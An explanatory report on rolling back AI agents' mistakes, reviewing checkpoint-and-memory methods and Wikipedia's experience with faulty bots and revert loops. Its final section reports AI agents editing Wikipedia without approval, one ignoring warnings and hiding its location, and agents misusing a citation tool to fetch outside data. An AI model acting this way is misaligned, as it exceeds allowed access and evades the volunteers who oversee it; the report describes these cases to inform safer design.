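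Returning the whole context to a checkpoint removes all of this, but it also removes whatever the agent learned from its mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep the lesson. Its program, also called AgentRewind, saves the agent's context and working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write itself a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint and adds the note, along with any from earlier rewinds.

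In one test of AgentRewind, an agent had to repair an image library and then build a catalogue, without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that carried on from there couldn't recreate the originals exactly. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed on all 26 further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it built the catalogue, kept its repairs, and used the right setting.

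Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. They also switched off one part of it at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No note | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files gave worse results than never rewinding, probably because the context then described files that had since changed. This is an inconsistent checkpoint within a single agent. The best alternative was restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, at 78.0%. After every submission, the agent also learned from the tests which requirement it had failed, whereas in a shop nobody may notice a mistake until a customer complains.

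### What an agent should remember after a rollback

A note that survives a rollback is an orphan message kept on purpose, since the agent that wrote it has returned to a state before it wrote the note. The note does no harm if it describes what happened in an earlier attempt, because a statement like "In an earlier attempt, the database showed a price of 60" stays true after the rollback. A note that describes the present, such as "the price is 60", doesn't stay true and can do harm.

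Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built this distinction into a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection. A reviewer, which uses the same model as the agent, checks the agent's progress at intervals and whenever the agent asks for a rollback. If the reviewer approves one, the method restores the agent's surroundings and context to a checkpoint from before the cause of the failure. It keeps a separate memory with four parts:

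- the goal of the task
- facts about how the environment works
- what earlier attempts achieved
- why the last attempt failed, and under what conditions

The memory deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation, which has to come from the restored checkpoint.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments, and questions that require web searches and files. With Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of their three models, the method completed 76.5% of tasks on average, compared with 73.5% for the best of the main alternatives. With the older DeepSeek-V3, it completed 69.4%, compared with 62.9%. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.8% of cases with both rollback and memory, 70.5% with only memory, and 69.4% with only rollback.

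In one failed run, a wrong memory undid the benefit of a correct rollback. The agent had to clean a cloth, but it first picked up a hand towel, and it could hold only one thing at a time. Every attempt to pick up the cloth produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed the failure to the objects instead of the agent's full hand, and the memory listed the cloth as something the agent couldn't pick up. The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

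If several agents share a memory, an error like this could mislead all of them. It would be safer to store what the agent did and observed, and to keep its explanation separate as a guess that agents should test in later attempts.

Neither paper tested several agents working on the same files or records. Each run had one acting agent and nobody else changing the environment, so the results don't show what happens to other people's work. AgentRewind restores the whole working folder except for some untracked files, so it would also erase any edits by Mira or Agent B. It can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service, and Yu and colleagues' method can't retract an email.

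### What people need to know

People remember what they read before a rollback, and they can pass it back to the agents. If nobody tells Mira that the price of 60 was a mistake, she may ask Agent B to "use the new price", which would put the mistake back in Agent B's context. The notice therefore has to include exactly what was wrong, when people could see it, and what the correct value is. "We restored the database" isn't enough, because Mira can't tell from it how much of what she remembers is still true.

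A rollback can also erase instructions that people gave an agent. Suppose Mira tells Agent B at 11:20 not to offer discounts, and someone later returns Agent B to its 11:00 checkpoint. Mira will assume that Agent B still has her instruction. Elnozahy and colleagues recommend saving every input from outside before a process uses it, because the outside world may not be able to send it again. The system could then give Agent B the instruction again after the rollback.

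Standing instructions can usually carry over after a rollback, but the agent should ask again for any approval of a particular piece of work. If Mira answered "yes, send it" to a draft that the rollback removed, giving Agent B her answer again could approve a different draft that she has never seen.

A useful notice to Mira might read: "From 10:05 to 14:00, the product record wrongly showed a price of 60 and a delivery of 20 units. The price is now 40 and the stock is 95. Your description is unchanged. We have returned Agent B to its 11:00 state and repeated your instruction about discounts. Please check anything else you did using the old price or stock. One customer received a quote for 600 that should have been 400, and is waiting for a correction from you." The customer needs to know only that the earlier quote was wrong and that the right total is 400.

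## Reverting bot edits in bulk on Wikipedia

Most of the recovery systems described so far have had only short tests, often with simulated users. Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt for more than twenty years with programs that make mistakes on pages people are also editing. Volunteers write these programs, called *bots*, for repetitive jobs such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that bots made about 15% of all edits in 2014.

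On Wikipedia, *reverting* an edit means reversing its effect with a new edit. The page's history keeps the old versions and shows which account made each one.

### What undo and rollback can remove

Wikipedia's *undo* removes one edit, or several in a row, however old they are. Like `git revert`, it uses a three-way merge to keep later edits. If a later edit conflicts, undo fails and the user has to change the text by hand. The software compares pages line by line, and a paragraph is normally one line. A later edit to a different sentence in the same paragraph can therefore block an undo.

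With one click, *rollback* removes the latest unbroken run of edits by one account to a page and restores the last version by someone else. If anyone else has edited the page since that run, rollback does nothing.

Suppose a bot called RefBot has edited an article about a lighthouse:

| Edit | Editor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | writes the article |
| 2 | RefBot | wrongly removes the source for the tower's height |
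| 3 | Mira | adds a paragraph about the keepers |
| 4 | RefBot | correctly repairs a dead link |
| 5 | RefBot | wrongly removes the source for the keepers' names |

The aim is to remove edits 2 and 5 and keep the rest:

| Method | Edits removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo edit 5, then edit 2 | 2 and 5 | correct |
| Rollback | 4 and 5 | the link is broken again, and the first source is still missing |
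| Open version 1 and save it again | 2 to 5 | Mira's paragraph is gone |

Rollback removes edit 4, RefBot's link repair, because nobody else edited the page between that edit and RefBot's mistake. It would do so even if the repair came a year before the mistake, because the timing and content of the edits make no difference. If Mira now corrects a comma as edit 6, rollback can't remove any of RefBot's edits, but undo still works as long as the comma is in another paragraph.

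When a bot has damaged many pages, some editors use a script that adds a button to the account's list of contributions. The button rolls back every listed page on which that account made the latest edit. If RefBot has edited 1,000 articles and people have since changed 100 of them, the script reverts 900 and skips the other 100. Skipping them protects people's work, as a conditional restore does, but someone has to go through those pages by hand, and they are probably the ones that people read and edit most. The script reverts nothing if a second bot tidies the formatting after each of RefBot's edits, because RefBot's edit is then never the latest.

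A clean-up bot can be more selective, because it can find and delete one exact notice even if people have rewritten the rest of the page. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes an approved bot that wrongly placed notices on a huge number of articles to request a summary box. After an administrator blocked it, another bot removed the notices. A clean-up bot should work from the faulty bot's list of edits, because a search for the notice alone would also find copies that people had added on purpose.

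### Who may revert

Anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page can undo an edit to it. Rollback is limited to administrators and editors whom an administrator trusts with it, because one click can remove a lot of work. The English edition's guideline allows rollback of widespread edits by a malfunctioning bot if users explain the reverts somewhere suitable, such as a discussion page.

Editors don't need the author's permission to revert an edit. Geiger and Halfaker describe widely cited advice called "Bold, Revert, Discuss", under which editors make the changes they think are right, accept that others may revert them, and then talk about them. Wikipedia can be less strict about who may revert than Warp, the recovery system for web applications, because a mistaken revert is itself an edit that someone else can revert.

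### How Cyberbot II damaged references

In July 2016, a bug in a bot called Cyberbot II set off the most intense exchange of reverts between two bots that Geiger and Halfaker found. Cyberbot II looked for references with dead links and added links to saved copies in the Internet Archive. The bug made it remove part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back. Cyberbot II then found the same dead link and damaged the reference again.

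The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. The article on the foreign relations of the Central African Republic had 41 of these reverts in four days. Several editors reported the problem to Cyberbot II's developer, who switched the bot off, found and fixed the bug, restarted it, and posted a short explanation.

If the bots only reverted each other, the page is either damaged or sound, depending on which one edited last, and undoing a single edit is enough to repair it, however long its history. Finding the damaged pages is harder. Bots on the English Wikipedia must leave a short *edit summary* with each change, but Cyberbot II's summaries still described its edits as "rescuing" sources while it was removing them, so a search of the summaries for deletions would have missed all of its mistakes. The exchange of reverts also drew attention only to references that AnomieBOT recognised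 as broken. If the bug had damaged others in a way that AnomieBOT didn't recognise, there would have been no reverts to notice.

### Rules that limit the damage

A bot needs approval before it can edit articles. On the English Wikipedia, its developer describes one specific task to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, and other editors can raise objections. The group can later withdraw approval if the developer doesn't respond to complaints.

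The bot normally has its own account, which makes bulk reverts possible because the account's list of contributions contains only the bot's edits. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the account's name should make clear that a program is editing, and the account must identify the bot's operator.

The policy also limits how fast bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that it usually requires ten seconds between edits, or five for bots that remove vandalism. A bot editing every ten seconds can still make 720 edits in two hours. In a 2008 discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, *Bot policy/Archive 23*, an editor complained of waking up to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. The editor suggested limiting new bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits, but that would still have allowed 600 edits in the same period. Someone replied that trials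 typically stop after 50 or 100 edits. A limit on the number of edits is safer than a limit on speed, because a bot that reaches it has to wait for a person, even if everyone is asleep.

Most fully approved bots have a label that hides their edits from the standard list of recent changes, so that people can follow human edits more easily. Geiger and Halfaker mention that some approval groups deliberately leave a bot without the label, which keeps its edits visible.

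Any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Some bots also check a particular wiki page before they edit and stop if anyone has written on it, so an ordinary editor can stop them without an administrator.

After the bot has stopped, its operator is responsible for repairing the damage. This is fair to the other volunteers, and the operator knows best what the bot was meant to do and which edits it got wrong. But someone else has to check the result, because an operator who misunderstood the task may misunderstand the repair too.

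### Counting how often bots revert bots

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied reverts between bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and linked each to its owner. To find reverts, they hashed each page's full text after every edit. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had restored the earlier version and undone every edit in between.

Over the ten years, each bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. The bot averages are high mainly because bots edit so much. On the English edition, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, whereas 7.9% of people's edits reverted another person.

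Bots also reverted each other more slowly than people did, typically about a month apart. In 46% of the pairs of English bots with any reverts, each had reverted the other, compared with 9% of pairs of people. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to help could end up fruitlessly reverting each other for years, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Matching complete texts works in any language, but it misses clean-ups that keep later edits. Suppose RefBot removes a source, Mira adds a paragraph, and another bot puts the source back while keeping her paragraph. The resulting text is new, so its hash matches no earlier version and the study counts no revert. If the second bot instead restores the version from before RefBot's edit, Mira's paragraph disappears and the study counts one revert, against RefBot. The data therefore can't show how often clean-ups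 kept or erased people's later work.

### Telling routine work from conflict

Geiger and Halfaker, both experienced Wikipedia editors, doubted that so many reverts meant conflict. Their first example is Addbot, which removed links between language editions in March 2013. Under the hash method, these removals counted as 146,614 reverts of other bots' edits in under three weeks. Wikipedia had moved the links to a central database, Wikidata, so the copies in the articles were no longer needed. Addbot's developer had requested approval and received it within two days, with no major objections.

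For their own study, they collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. They sorted them in stages:

1. They measured how long each revert came after the original edit, and whether the other bot reverted back. For articles, the median delay was 62 days, and 93.9% of the reverts got no response.
2. They chose cases with very high, very low and middling values, and read the page histories, approval requests and discussions to find out what each bot was doing.
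3. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for the edit summaries, so that a program could sort similar cases.
4. They compared a random sample from each group with the actual changes to the text, and corrected the patterns where necessary.

These are their results for articles on the English Wikipedia:

| Type of revert | Share |
|---|---|
| Updating or removing links between language editions | 49.4% |
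| Fixing redirects | 45.2% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% |
| Known conflicts between bots | 1.4% |
| Unsorted | 1.1% |
| Other reverts labelled "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |

A redirect is a page that sends readers to another title. When someone renames an article from B to C, an old redirect from A to B has to be changed to point to C. Several bots do this, and whichever finds the redirect first fixes it. In 2009, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect. Another editor later removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Under the hash method, this counts as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, although both bots were correctly following decisions that people had made.

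Timing can also show that a revert is routine. One bot adds a notice when an administrator temporarily protects a page from editing, and another removes it when the protection ends. These reverts peak at 7 and 30 days after the notice is added, the most common lengths of protection.

Geiger and Halfaker estimated that no more than 4% of the reverts in articles across all seven editions were genuine conflict. For a stricter estimate, they excluded the types they had identified as routine and counted only reverts made within 180 days, on pages where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

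Their conclusion is more convincing than the earlier one because they checked what the bots were doing. The two papers agree on much of the evidence, though. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the reverts came from bots handling links between languages, and believed the problem had ended when Wikidata took over those links. The later paper's sorting relies heavily on edit summaries, which can be wrong, as Cyberbot II's were. The random checks reduce that risk but don't remove it.

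Someone who investigates a group of AI agents could make the same mistake as the first study. If Agent B changes a price that Agent A set, the log alone doesn't show whether the agents disagree or Mira has approved a new price. To tell which, an investigator needs the log to cite the instruction behind each change. Many Wikipedia bots already do this by naming the relevant discussion in the edit summary.

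### How two correct bots can revert each other forever

From April 2010 to October 2012, two working bots reverted each other 41 times on a list of mathematical topics. Mathbot updated the list daily and wrote the article's title twice in each link, as the destination and as the display text. Every month or two, FrescoBot removed the repetition, which didn't change how the link looked to readers. Geiger and Halfaker found no real disagreement between the two developers, and Mathbot's behaviour changed after somebody mentioned the problem.

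Write M(x) for the page that Mathbot produces from version x, and F(x) for the page that FrescoBot produces. The exchange can stop by itself only at a version that neither bot would change:

M(x) = x and F(x) = x

If Mathbot always uses the long form and FrescoBot always uses the short one, there is no version of the page that both bots would leave unchanged. Testing each bot separately wouldn't reveal this conflict, because running either one twice changes nothing the second time. The developers would have to run both bots on the same page.

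Bots can also repeatedly undo each other's edits because they take instructions from different places. In 2009, Wikipedians decided to replace the category "Super NES games" with one that spelled out the console's full name. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to update a redirect that RussBot followed. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed and removed the redirect. Storing the decision in one place that both bots read would have prevented the loop.

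English Wikipedia forbids editors from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, with a few exceptions such as reverting obvious vandalism. Its bot policy applies the site's rules to bots too. Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT each averaged about five reverts a day on their worst page, so a program that enforced the limit would have stopped them early. But it would never have stopped Mathbot and FrescoBot, which took months to make that many.

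A bot could instead stop whenever another account reverses its edit, no matter how much later, and ask a person before repeating it. This would catch slow loops, but it would also stop the bots that fix redirects, since they have to repeat an old edit whenever someone moves an article back to a former title. A better rule is to let a bot repeat a reversed edit only if a person, rather than another bot, has made a new decision since the reversal, such as renaming the article.

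Some loops come from real disagreements, which no such rule can settle. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to pages that list several meanings of a term. Mathematics editors found this useful, but Wikipedia's guidelines discourage it, and other bots kept correcting the links. Dozens of people argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that the public lists would follow the guidelines and Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

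### AI agents and AI-written text

In March 2026, an AI agent edited Wikipedia without asking for approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent's account, also called TomWikiAssist, began writing about AI safety and forecasting in the first week of the month. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then confirmed that it was an AI, and an editor blocked the account. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the account was blocked for running unapproved bot scripts.

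The agent objected to how editors had treated it, arguing in a blog post that its edits "cited verifiable sources", as quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Editors turned at least one of its articles, on a website called Long Bets, into a redirect and left the old text in the page history. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to hide its location. That account was also blocked.

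Wikipedia's older rules were a poor fit for AI agents because they were designed for fast bots. The Wikipedian points out that an agent can match a person's editing speed and volume. An edit limit doesn't stop such an agent, and its edits are hard to collect if its account looks like a person's.

Later in March, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on AI-generated content. The old one had only banned using AI to generate whole new articles. Editors may still use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own (Reporters' Lab, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The guideline also makes an exception for translation. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that the site didn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson,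 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

Editors can delete an obviously AI-generated draft without the usual waiting period, but removing AI-written text in bulk from existing articles is much harder. A faulty bot tends to make the same mistake on every page, so one decision can cover all of its edits. A language model, however, may write one sound paragraph and then cite a source that doesn't support the next. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) lists unreliable citations among the problems described by a volunteer in Wikipedia's AI clean-up group. Editors have to check each source, and rolling back the whole account would remove good work along with the bad.

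People paste chatbot text into articles from their own accounts and mix it with sentences they wrote themselves, so editors can no longer tell from the account which edits to check.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. According to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), the agents made some of the edits to try to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The foundation said that almost all of the edits were tests and that none were on pages visible to general readers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). The damage to articles was therefore small, but the foundation was concerned about how much effort it took to discover the edits. It published a list of them, which gives volunteers a starting point that they would normally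 get from a bot's own account.

### What works without Wikipedia's history and community

Wikipedia's editors can revert first and discuss later because the reverted text stays in the page history, where anyone can restore it. A shop whose database overwrites old values should settle any disagreement before reverting anything.

Because the edit history is public, strangers can also find mistakes. In every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved it, but the data wouldn't include bot mistakes that nobody reverted. A company with private logs and three employees has far fewer people who might notice a mistake, so it needs scheduled checks of its agents' work.

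Long discussions like the one about Mathbot depend on volunteers who are willing to spend two months on a list of links. A shop can't wait that long to settle a price, but it can simply let one person with authority, perhaps Mira, decide. The shop could immediately give its agents separate accounts, short trials and stop pages, and make their operators responsible for repairing damage, because none of these measures needs a public history or a large community.

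Wikipedia's edit history, like most databases, records what people wrote but not what they read, so it can't show which other articles have copied a bot's mistake.
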